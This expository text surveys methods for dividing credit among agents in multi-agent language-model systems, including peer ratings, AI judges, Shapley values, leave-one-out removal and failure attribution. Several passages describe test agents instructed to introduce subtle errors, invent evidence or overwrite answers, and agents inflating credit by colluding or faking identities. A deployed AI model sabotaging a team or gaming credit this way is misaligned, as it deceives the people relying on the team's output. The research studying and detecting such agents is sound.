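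1. Each agent rates the previous round's answers from 1 to 5, and the system rescales its ratings so that they add up to 1.
2. The agents in the last round get starting scores. Working backwards, the system multiplies each rating by the score of the agent that gave it, and adds up the results for each answer.
3. The system adds up each agent's scores over all rounds and keeps the agents with the highest totals.

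For example, three agents X, Y and Z might start with a third each and give these ratings, after rescaling, in every round:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by X | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ratings by Y | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ratings by Z | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score one round back | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Score two rounds back | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Z prefers its own answers, but the others rate Z poorly, so Z's ratings count for less in the second step back. This weighting makes sense if agents that give good answers are also good raters. But among the students who graded one another's coursework, the better students were not clearly more reliable graders.

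DyLAN scores each agent using other agents' ratings of its answers. An agent that copies a good answer from the previous round can earn as high a rating as the agent that found it. DyLAN rescales ratings the same way WebPA does, so it doesn't correct exactly for a rater like Dev.

Liu and colleagues tested DyLAN mainly with GPT-3.5. On 164 programming problems, reducing a team of 12 to its eight highest-scoring agents raised the success rate from 76.2% to 82.9%. They kept four code writers and four reviewers, so they didn't need to decide whether writing is harder than reviewing. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, keeping four of seven agents raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.5% and roughly halved the number of calls to the model.

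The largest gain was in college mathematics, from 40% to 65%. The experiment used only a fifth of the questions, about 20 in this subject, so the gain is about five more right answers. The selected team consisted of a mathematician, a programmer, an economist and a lawyer, all the same AI model with different role descriptions.

Liu and colleagues argue that such gains show the scores capture the agents' actual contributions. But the gains alone can't establish this, because removing agents also leaves the others with fewer answers to read. A smaller team might do better for that reason even if the scores were inaccurate.

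Later systems have kept parts of this design. *DRF* (2025) also passes peer ratings backwards but weights them by the rater's reputation, which would give a reputable but harsh rater more influence. *GraphMAS* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that make predictions from graph data, includes a version of DyLAN that ranks the agents' answers. Ranking removes the effect of a rater's severity, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can produce the same ranking, but it also hides how much better one answer is than another.

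### Credibility scoring: an AI judge divides the credit

Peer ratings are easy to manipulate if some of the agents are malicious. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, make this criticism of DyLAN and use a separate AI judge instead. After each question, the judge reads the agents' messages and estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's answer. The team also gets a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of the answer. The system then updates each agent's credibility:

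new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

For the next question, a coordinating model gives more weight to the answers of credible agents.

The published examples don't quite follow this formula. In one of them, five agents give a wrong answer and the reward is −1. Under the formula, an agent with a contribution of zero should keep its old credibility, but its credibility rises from 0.484 to 0.494. The numbers fit a rule that first subtracts an equal share, 0.2, from each agent's contribution. Under that rule, an agent that contributed less than average to a failure gains credibility.

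The same example shows how much an agent's credibility depends on the judge. One agent gave the wrong answer throughout the discussion, and the judge scored its contribution at 0.20, which left its credibility unchanged. Another held the right answer for the first half, and the judge scored its contribution at 0.40, which lowered its credibility. It isn't obvious that the judge blamed the right agent, though the messages may justify its scores.

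Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five agents, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. Credibility scoring raised accuracy in nearly every combination of AI model, test and communication pattern they report. Qwen2.5 agents that exchanged messages over random links improved from 65% to 75.5% on school mathematics problems. In another combination, accuracy fell by seven points. On the mathematics problems, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring even though most of the agents were adversarial, probably in part because the honest agents sometimes persuaded the adversarial ones.

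The results also depended heavily on the judge's ability. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 54%. On 50 programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often approved code that didn't work. The system solved 12% or 16% of these problems, depending on the communication pattern, while a single agent had solved 32% before any discussion.

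The researchers knew which agents were adversarial, so they could check the credibility scores against the agents' actual roles. In the runs they highlight, the adversarial agents' credibility fell, which is better evidence about the scores than accuracy alone. But telling saboteurs from honest agents is easier than dividing credit among honest ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues also say that the judge imitates the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. They base this on similar credibility trends in teams with and without communication, not on a comparison of the judge's scores with Shapley values for the same runs.

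### Holos: ranking agents by their links

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Holos*, describe a platform with more than a million agents that compete for parts of larger tasks. A separate AI evaluator scores each result from 0 to 10. The platform's ranking method, AgentRank, treats successes as positive links between agents and failures as negative ones. With the default settings, an agent's credit is

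15 + 0.85 × (credit gained through positive links − credit lost through negative links)

The amounts of credit an agent gains and loses depend on the agents that hand work to it. If a planner has a credit of 100 and a coder accounts for 30% of the planner's positive links, the coder gains 30 before the multiplication by 0.85. The coder loses credit in the same way for its share of the planner's negative links.

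This has an odd consequence. Suppose a planner with a credit of 100 gives 100 jobs to three coders, and each job creates one link of equal weight:

| Coder | Successes | Failures | Share of successes | Share of failures | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 67 | 0 | 82% | 0% | 84 |
| Mediocre | 15 | 15 | 18% | 83% | −40 |
| Malicious | 0 | 3 | 0% | 17% | 1 |

The mediocre coder succeeds half the time but ranks below one that never succeeds, because it did more jobs and so has a larger share of the planner's failures. Nie and colleagues saw mediocre agents sometimes rank below malicious ones in their simulations. They attribute this to the mediocre agents' larger number of failures and treat it as a sign that the method is sensitive. It looks more like a flaw, because a user choosing between the two should prefer the mediocre agent.

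The formula also doesn't distinguish a coder's own mistakes from failures caused by a bad plan. If the evaluator marks the coder's result as a failure and the platform turns that into a negative link to the coder, the formula penalizes the coder for the planner's error.

Nie and colleagues tested the ranking in a simulated market where they set each agent's ability in advance. Over 1,000 rounds of 100 tasks, the rank correlation between ability and total revenue reached about 0.998. Because this correlation is based on revenue, it doesn't measure how accurately the method divided credit for a joint result. Less able agents generally received less credit, but the tasks were simulated too, so the result doesn't show that an AI evaluator can judge real work. In another simulation, excellent agents ended up with 87.5% of the tasks, mediocre ones with 9.6% and malicious ones with 2.9%. Nie and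 colleagues acknowledge that agents could still inflate their credit by colluding or creating fake identities.

### CANTANTE: comparing several runs of one task

A judge who sees only one run has to guess what a better planner would have changed. Zehle (2026), in *CANTANTE*, instead shows the judge several runs of the same task in which the agents had different prompts. The aim is to find a good prompt for each agent:

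1. For each agent, the system proposes several prompts, typically nine.
2. It combines them into nine versions of the pipeline and runs every version on the same tasks.
3. An AI judge compares the runs in groups of three. It sees each agent's output and the score of the whole run, and gives every agent a credit from −1 (harmful) to +1 (helpful).
4. The system averages the credits for each prompt over all the tasks and uses the averages to propose better prompts.

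The judge's instructions include an example of inherited errors. A planner guesses that the answer to a simple equation is 5 when it is 4, a formatter presents the 5 neatly, and a critic approves it. The instructions recommend credits of −1.0 for the planner, +1.0 for the formatter and −0.8 for the critic. This is fair to the formatter, but its work made no difference to the run, which failed anyway. The credit therefore measures how well an agent did its job more than what it contributed.

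Trying every combination of nine prompts for each of three agents would take 729 runs per task. CANTANTE needs only nine because it runs the agents' first prompts together, then their second prompts, and so on. But since these prompts always run together, you can't tell from the scores which of them helped, just as you can't use project marks to separate the contributions of students who always work together. CANTANTE relies on the judge to work this out from the transcripts.

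Zehle compared CANTANTE with two earlier methods for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2. The programming test used a planner, a coder and a checker. The table shows accuracy averaged over three repetitions.

| Prompts | Programming | School mathematics | Questions that need several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5.5% | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| GEPA | 23.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% |
| MIPROv2 | 18.4% | 69.8% | 14.2% |
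| CANTANTE | 41.9% | 82.3% | 11.9% |

These gains could come from CANTANTE's method of writing new prompts rather than from the credits. Zehle tested this by replacing each agent's credit with the score of the whole run. With the same number of improvement steps, accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 84.0% to 70.6%. But judging takes computation, and the version without credits reached 79.6% when it could use that computation for extra steps. The credits therefore probably carry some information beyond the team's score, but the gain with equal computation was only 4.4 points in a single repetition. That is about the same as the standard deviation between repetitions of CANTANTE's own results on this test, which was 4.35 points.

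Another result raises doubts about the credits. On the mathematics test, three agents solve each problem independently and a fourth combines their answers. The three have the same job, but the first agent's credits barely correlated with the team's score, while the third agent's correlated most strongly. Zehle suggests that the fourth agent gives more weight to the answers it reads last, which would mean the third agent has more influence. But the judge could also favor later answers, and then the difference would be an error in the credits. Shuffling the order separately for the fourth agent and for the judge would show which explanation is right.

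### Crediting only what survives

*Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Tritthart and Zehle, October 2026) extended this method from choosing prompts to choosing agents. Its system, CATS, draws four teams from a fixed pool of agents and runs them on the same 100 tasks. A judge compares the four runs of each task and gives out credits. CATS then makes agents with low credits less likely to appear in the next round. After four rounds, it keeps the best team.

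For programming tasks, the judge also sees a log of what each agent did and is instructed to trust it over an agent's own description of its work. When several agents write code, only code that remains in the final program earns credit, as in Hundhausen and colleagues' counts of students' code. In a published example, the judge gave zero to a tester whose tests no coder used.

The rule makes it harder for an agent to earn credit by being busy, but it can undervalue indirect help. An agent can earn credit for notes and tests only if another agent visibly reads them and then changes the program. It might earn nothing for a draft that a second coder rewrites completely, even if the rewrite uses the draft's central idea.

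CATS also subtracts the average credit for each task. An agent with a credit of 0.2 gets −0.3 on a task where the average is 0.5, and +0.3 where the average is −0.1. This corrects for easy tasks and for tasks where the judge was generous, without distinguishing between the two.

Tritthart and Zehle ran each search three times and tested the selected teams on 100 new tasks. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, CATS teams solved 48.0%, compared with 42.7% for teams from a similar search that used only team scores and 39.7% for a single agent. The CATS teams used 54% fewer tokens than the score-only teams and outscored them in all three repetitions, by eight, six and two points.

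On an easier programming test, CATS solved 80.7% and the best of 16 randomly drawn teams solved 80.3%. Drawing teams at random uses no credits, so a good result on this test is very weak evidence that the credits are accurate.

A more informative test used a pool of ten agents, six of which had harmful instructions, such as to invent evidence or overwrite the final answer. The judge didn't know which. CATS excluded all six in all three repetitions, a result that choosing teams of the same sizes at random would match about once in 6,750 attempts. The best randomly drawn teams contained two harmful agents on average, yet their accuracy was only two percentage points lower than that of CATS (57.7% compared with 59.7%).

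The judge can therefore recognise some agents that are openly trying to do damage. Tritthart and Zehle don't claim much more than this. They haven't compared the credits with human judgments, and they don't treat the credits as causal effects, partly because other research found that AI judges are poor at predicting what happens when an agent is removed.

The reported correlation between the average credit in a run and whether the run succeeded was 0.86, but the judge had seen the score. A judge who knows that a team succeeded may think better of everyone on it, so the correlation could be a sign of bias. Hiding the score from the judge would show how much of the credit depends on it.

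### Whether any system estimates severity

None of these systems estimates how severe its raters are. Some of them remove part of its effect in other ways:

| System | What it treats as evidence | What happens to severity |
|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | Agents' ratings of one another's answers | Each rater's scores add up to 1 |
| Credibility scoring | A judge's division of the contribution, and the team's reward | The contributions add up to 1, but a harsh judge can still lower the reward |
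| Holos | An evaluator's scores and the links between agents | The ranking formula has no correction |
| CANTANTE | A judge's comparison of several runs | The same judge rates all the runs it compares |
| CATS | A judge's comparison of runs and of what each agent did | The system subtracts the average credit for each task |

A judge's severity often doesn't matter when one judge rates everything, as in CANTANTE. It matters more in Holos, where the published procedure compares the evaluator's score with a threshold, so updating to a harsher version of the evaluator could turn successes into failures.

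A judge's severity is harder to notice when it differs between roles. A judge that generally scores checkers more harshly than coders would make the checkers look weak, and a system like CATS might remove them. Subtracting the average for each task wouldn't prevent this.

In the main tests of CANTANTE and CATS, one AI model filled all the roles, so the credits could only help to choose a prompt or a set of roles, not the best model.

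## Measuring an agent's contribution by removing or replacing it

A user can measure an agent's contribution by experiment instead of inferring it from ratings or a judge's report. For example, they can run a pipeline again on the same tasks without the checker and count how many more tasks fail. Ana's team can't do this with Chloe, because it can't write its report a second time without her and keep everything else the same. With agents, the user still has to decide which groups to compare and what, if anything, should replace the missing agent.

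### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest measure is *leave-one-out*, the team's success rate minus its success rate without one agent. Suppose a planner, a coder and a checker together solve 80% of a set of tasks. The planner and coder solve 60% without the checker, and no other group solves anything. Leave-one-out then gives the planner 0.8, the coder 0.8 and the checker 0.2. These scores add up to 1.8, more than the team's success rate of 0.8, because the planner and the coder each get full credit for successes that needed both of them.

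The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total exactly. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each agent with the rise in the success rate when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, checker | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
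| Planner, checker, coder | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, checker | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Coder, checker, planner | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker, planner, coder | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Checker, coder, planner | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.067 |

Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to 0.8. For a team of n agents, the same average is

Shapley value of i = sum over all groups S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

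Here v is a group's success rate and s is the number of agents in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i. This is the only rule under which the credits add up to the total, agents that add the same amount to every group get equal credit, an agent that never adds anything gets none, and an agent's credit for the sum of two scores is the sum of its credits for each.

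A user deciding whether the checker is worth its cost needs the 0.2, because that is what the team would lose without it. The checker's Shapley value is much lower because in four of the six orders it joins while the planner or the coder is still missing, and nobody would run a team like that. The Shapley value is more useful when credits have to add up to the team's total, for example when the firms that own the agents split a fee.

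### When two agents can do the same job

Suppose a team consists of two interchangeable coders. Either one alone solves 80% of the tasks, and so do both together. Removing either coder changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each 0.4, because whichever coder joins first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Removing every agent with a leave-one-out score of 0 would eliminate both coders, so it is safer to remove one agent and then measure again.

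An agent's Shapley value also depends on how replaceable its teammates are. If a spare coder joins the three-agent pipeline and the success rates stay the same, the planner's value rises from 0.367 to 0.483, while each coder gets only 0.117. The planner does the same work as before but gets more credit because the team no longer depends on one particular coder.

### Four ways to change an agent

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four ways of changing an agent:

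| Change | What takes the agent's place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing | Does the team need anyone in this role? |
| Imagined removal | Nothing, but an AI judge estimates the result without a new run | What does the judge expect the team to lose? |
| Model replacement | Another AI model with the same role, instructions and tools | Does it matter which model has this role? |
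| Prompt improvement | The same model with better instructions | How much would better instructions help? |

Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks: PlanCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling and email), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). On each, they tried four team structures, in which the agents worked independently, shared their findings with one another, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or both shared findings and reported to an orchestrator. The teams had four or five workers, few enough to run every possible group. All the agents were GPT-5.4, and the replacement model was GPT-OSS-120B. Each version of a team attempted 100 tasks three times.

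An agent's measured contribution could depend heavily on which change was tested. In LiveCodeBench teams without an orchestrator, removing the coder had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64, depending on the structure, but improving the coder's instructions gained only 0.02 to 0.03. In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator hurt most, by 0.16 to 0.34, but switching its model to GPT-OSS-120B changed the success rate by only −0.04 to +0.03. Across all agents and teams, removing an agent did harm in 91% of cases, while replacing its model helped in 46%.

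The coder's removal value is large partly because no other agent in the experiment had the tool for writing a program. Even a mediocre coder would have scored highly. A high removal value therefore shows that the role is necessary, not that the agent is good at it.

This suggests measuring the change one actually intends to make. Lu and colleagues tested the idea by giving improved instructions to just one agent per team. When they chose the agent by its removal value, following an earlier method, teams solved 44.2% of tasks on average. When they chose it by the leave-one-out effect of the new instructions, teams solved 48.0%. (The better method needs improved instructions for every agent before it can choose between them.)

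An agent's contribution also depends on what the user scores. Lu and colleagues replaced the models in MDTeamGPT, a team of AI doctors, one at a time. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy on medical exam questions but raised the score on an ethics test by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both. Replacing the three agents that seemed to hold back the ethics score raised it by four percentage points without changing exam accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. The four-point gain amounts to eight answers, since the ethics test had only 200 questions.

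### What to put in the empty place

In the example, every group without the planner scores zero. This might mean the coder can't work without a plan, or just that the software stops when its first step is missing. If the user instead sends the request straight to the coder, and the coder and checker solve 50% of the tasks, the planner's leave-one-out score falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Lu and colleagues warn that giving zero to teams that can't run mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

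*PublicAgent* (2025), a system that analyses public data, avoids the problem of incomplete pipelines crashing by having its orchestrator do the missing agent's job. AI judges rated the reports, and across five AI models, versions without the analysis agent lost 76% to 100% of comparisons with the full system. This method measures how much better a specialist does the job than the orchestrator, which is probably closer to what a user wants to know than whether the pipeline crashes without the specialist.

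Removing an agent can also take away information that only it could see. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, demonstrated this with a tool instead of an agent. Their AI agent answered questions by querying databases, using a tool that translated its requests into database code. The agent saw the names of the tables and columns only in that code.

On 197 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, removing the tool lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Khoeurn and colleagues then replaced it with a lookup that gave the agent the names but translated nothing. This version did 24.9 points better than having no tool and 18.3 points better than the original system:

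6.6 (effect of the whole tool) = 24.9 (seeing the names) − 18.3 (harm from the translator)

The total was small because two large effects in opposite directions mostly canceled out. The same pattern could occur if the planner is the only agent that reads the user's files. Removing the planner and giving those files to the coder would show whether the team needed the plan or only the information in the files.

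### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

Running every version of a team is expensive, so some researchers instead ask an AI model to predict what the team would have done without an agent. Lu and colleagues spent $213 on one complete set of leave-one-out runs on PlanCraft, covering all four team structures, and $3 on having a model predict the results instead.

The predictions didn't match the real runs in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated success more strongly. More elaborate judging methods, such as having the judge criticise and revise its first answer, didn't reliably help.

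The judges were better at ordering the groups than at predicting how well they would do. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator but no direct contact between workers, the judges' predicted success rates had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 with the real ones. But the judges overestimated success so much that predicting the true average for every group would have been more accurate. In teams where the workers also talked to each other, even the order was mostly wrong. The judges did best on LiveCodeBench when the agents worked independently, because a group without the coder obviously can't produce a program.

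The tested judges underestimated the harm of removing agents, perhaps because it is easy to imagine the remaining agents stepping in and hard to foresee how they would fail. A user who relied on these judges could remove an agent that the team needed.

### Whether the Shapley value is worth its cost

Leave-one-out for n agents needs n + 1 versions of the team, including the full one. The exact Shapley value needs every non-empty group, which is 2ⁿ − 1 versions:

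| Agents | Versions for leave-one-out | Versions for Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |

Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out usually identified the same key agents and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The reduction was only 2.2- to 3.3-fold when agents were actually removed, probably because many of the extra groups are small and use few tokens. The largest reduction came from model replacement, where every version still has all its agents.

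For removal, the rankings from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.82. The rankings agreed most when one agent was indispensable, such as the coder or the orchestrator. The correlation fell to 0.50 and 0.10 in two real WorkBench teams where, as in the example of the interchangeable coders, two agents had the same job, handling customers and email.

The disagreements made little difference to the decisions. Lu and colleagues ranked the agents by each method, changed the highest-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rate over all the steps. Leave-one-out's average was only 0.004 below Shapley's, compared with a typical value of 0.38. This measure somewhat understates the differences between rankings, because it includes the steps where no agents or all agents have changed, which are the same for every ranking. Still, the result suggests starting with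 leave-one-out and testing pairs of agents when they could stand in for each other.

### Randomness between runs

An AI agent can solve a task on one run and fail on the next, so some apparent contributions are due to luck. If the full pipeline solves 80 of 100 tasks and the version without a checker solves 60 of another 100, the checker's contribution is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Measuring a two-point contribution with a margin of error of two points would take around 3,000 runs of each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

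Removing an agent or replacing its model often has a small effect. In Lu and colleagues' main experiments, half of the Shapley values for removal were below 0.026 in size, and half of those for model replacement were below 0.012. Even when they repeated real removals on PlanCraft, the two sets of success rates had rank correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86. The order of the less important agents in such rankings probably isn't very reliable.

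The reliability formula from G theory also gives the number of runs needed when runs take the place of raters. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between versions of a system. If this share is 25%, it takes 12 runs to reach a reliability of 0.80. The share has to be estimated first, which also takes repeated runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) studied a similar share, the one that comes from differences between tasks. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks, but needed at least 32 for complex reasoning.

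Overall success rates can be steadier than this suggests, since luck on individual tasks averages out. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, repeating the whole test three times gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points for two models. Rescoring the same runs with the AI judge gave 0.95 and 0.79. With so little noise, one comparison can detect a 20-point contribution, but not a two-point one.

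### From the team's score to single messages

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, proposed using such credits to train agents. Their method turns the score of a successful run into credit for each agent, and then for each message:

1. To find the score of a group, the system replays the original run until a missing agent's first turn. From then on, a fixed baseline, such as an empty message or a simpler model, takes that agent's turns, and the other agents write new messages.
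2. The system calculates each agent's Shapley value from these scores.
3. A judge labels each message +1 if it fits the agent's overall effect on the team, −1 if it works against that effect, and 0 if it does neither.
4. The system divides the agent's Shapley value among its k messages.

The credit for a message is

Shapley value × [1/k + λ(label − agent's average label)]

where λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose the coder has a Shapley value of 0.367 and sends three messages with the labels +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, they get 0.214, 0.122 and 0.031, which add up to 0.367. (If an agent's Shapley value is negative, the signs reverse, and messages that fit its harmful effect lose the most.) A failed run has a score of zero and so no reward to divide, and there the method looks for the first harmful message instead.

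Yang and colleagues report no experiments. The Shapley value divides the difference between the full team's score and the score with every agent replaced by its baseline. Their claim that the credits always add up to the team's score is therefore true only if the all-baseline team scores zero. If simple models in all three roles solve 30% of the tasks and the full team solves 80%, the credits add up to 0.5. The choice of baseline affects this total as well as each agent's share, and Yang and colleagues do warn that a weak baseline makes specialists look too valuable.

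They also write that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another agent's work. This is true under leave-one-out, but the two interchangeable coders each get a Shapley value of 0.4, half of the total.

For larger teams, Yang and colleagues suggest sampling a few hundred random orders in which agents join, instead of running every possible group. With ten agents, 200 orders already involve 2,000 joining steps, more than the 1,023 possible groups, so sampling that many orders saves little unless the team is larger.

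Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure the value of a message by comparing it with alternatives. They have the agent write several messages at one point in a run, let the rest of the team finish the task several times from each, and then compare the average results. This avoids giving later agents an empty message in place of the plan they normally read, as removal does. They might never see such a message in a real run. Chen and colleagues prove that the error removal causes in a message's credit doesn't shrink with more runs. The error is the same for all alternatives at one point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

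This method works only if the system can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. This is easy when the agents only read recorded text. If a coding agent has already changed a live database, replaying its messages isn't enough, because the system must also restore the database to its earlier state.

The results for a single message are noisy. If the user tries n alternatives and finishes the run c times from each, the error variance of one message's credit is σ²n ÷ [c(n − 1)], where σ² is the variance between repeated finishes. With four alternatives, four finishes each and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.29. Even so, in a team of two agents, message rankings based on four finishes per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16, close to the 0.73 correlation between two sets of 16. A model trained to predict the value of messages reached a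 correlation of only 0.29.

Researchers have now trained agents with both kinds of credit. Chen and colleagues' method beat the better of two other training methods by 8.3 percentage points on a mathematics test. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports that agents trained with Shapley-based credit improved on single agents by an average of 23.7% and on other multi-agent methods by an average of 14.1% across four benchmarks.

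### Reading contribution from the run that took place

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue against measuring contribution by removing or replacing agents. When someone removes an agent, the others read different messages and write different answers, so the new run differs from the original by more than the missing agent. The approach also costs money, adds randomness and ignores most of what the agents wrote. They think contribution should be measured from the original run.

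Their algorithm, SLIC, starts from the points the team's output earned under a marking scheme. An AI model traces each point back through the messages to the statements it rests on and records which agent made each step. SLIC then works out which groups of agents were sufficient to earn each point and divides the point among the agents using the Shapley formula.

In one of their examples, four agents treat a patient. Agent A extracts the symptoms from the records, and B uses them to reach a diagnosis. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the records. B also works out that the patient needs a reduced dose, and D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription.

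| Result | Points | Sufficient group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10 | A and B together, or C alone | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Prescription | 20 | A, B and D together | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Total | 30 | | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Leave-one-out on the same groups would give C no credit, because A and B could have made the diagnosis without C. SLIC credits C for the work it did, which fits the common view that when Ana and Dev each spot the same fatal error, both deserve credit.

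Jiang and colleagues first tested whether SLIC reproduces ordinary Shapley values. Three agents answered separate parts of 50 medical questions, and the system combined their answers. SLIC's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact Shapley rankings, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a judge that simply estimated each agent's share. SLIC used about 14 calls to an AI model per question instead of 96. With four agents, its correlation fell to 0.67.

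This test was favourable to SLIC. The agents didn't read each other's work, so removing one couldn't change what the others wrote, and the main difficulty that SLIC is supposed to avoid didn't arise. The main analysis also left out marking criteria on which the scoring model gave contradictory outputs. In a sample of 206 criteria, 22% had contradictory outputs for at least one group of agents.

A second test used four workflows in which agents did read each other's messages. Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into one agent's work at a time, or removed the agent, and measured how much the score fell. The order of these losses correlated with SLIC's credits at an average of 0.87 for moderate and strong errors, 0.61 for weak errors and 0.81 for removal.

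Each of these correlations compares average values for only five agents, and one of the five passed the text on unchanged, so it was easy to place near the bottom. Without that agent, the published averages give a mean correlation of 0.65 for removal instead of 0.81. The sizes of the credits could also be far off. In the medical workflow, the agent that recommended the next step got 22% of the credit, but its removal accounted for 78% of the total loss.

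Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the AI model had traced the statements correctly. They deleted the earlier statements that a later one supposedly rested on, then had the same agent write its message again. In 149 of 160 cases, the later statement mostly disappeared, while harmless rewording made no difference. These results are good evidence for the individual links, but they don't show how many links SLIC missed. The check also required rerunning agents, so even this approach relies on reruns for validation.

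When other AI models did the tracing, the rankings of agents stayed similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. But for three of the four alternative models, only 6% to 10% of the links found by either the alternative or the original model were found by both.

The best reply to Jiang and colleagues is that a record of a run shows what the agents used but not whether they needed it. If the coder follows the planner's plan, SLIC gives the planner credit for the working program. But the coder might have thought of the same plan alone, in which case the planner made no difference. The record doesn't contain the program the coder would have written without the planner, so a user who wants to know whether to keep paying for the planner has to run the pipeline without it.

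SLIC is more useful for dividing credit for one finished piece of work, especially when nobody can recreate the conditions in which the agents produced it. Even then, an agent with a low credit score can do a lot of damage. Jiang and colleagues built a workflow in which several specialist agents did the real work and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. The final agent got very little credit, but corrupting its output sharply lowered the workflow's score.

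## Naming the agent that caused a failure

When a run fails, the developer usually has a transcript of what each agent did and wants to know what to fix. *Failure attribution* means naming the responsible agent and the *decisive step*. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common definition of the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

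Suppose the planner, coder and checker again have to merge two customer lists:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the coder to treat entries with the same email address as one customer |
| 2 | Coder | Writes a program that compares names instead |
| 3 | Checker | Runs the program and reports that it crashes on blank lines |
| 4 | Coder | Fixes the crash and reports that the program is finished |
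| 5 | Checker | Tests it on a list in which no two customers share a name, and approves it |

The finished program deletes one of two customers called John Smith. Step 2 is the decisive step because the run would have succeeded if the coder had compared email addresses there. *Agent accuracy* is the share of failures in which a method names the right agent, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it names the right step. A judge that names step 4, the coder's fix for blank lines, has the right agent but the wrong step, and a developer who trusted it would inspect that fix and find nothing wrong.

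### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. The "hand-crafted" part has 58 runs of Magentic-One, a human-designed team in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer. The "algorithm-generated" part has 126 runs of teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled. These names refer to how the teams were built, and the failures in both parts happened naturally. For each failure, experts chose one agent and one step as the cause, and settled disagreements by discussion.

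The table shows results for methods run without the reference answer, which is the correct solution to the task. Liao and colleagues' EMFA traces which steps used information from which others, looks for loops in which the agents made no progress, and uses a model to pick the decisive step from up to four candidates. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether agents faithfully used the information they received, then gives these findings to a decision model called Jev, which can still name any step.

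| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One prompt with the whole transcript (Liao and colleagues) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| One question to Jev (Guo and colleagues) | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

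On the hand-crafted part, EMFA leads BLADE in step accuracy by a single run. On the algorithm-generated part, asking Jev one question does about as well as EMFA, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the method built around it.

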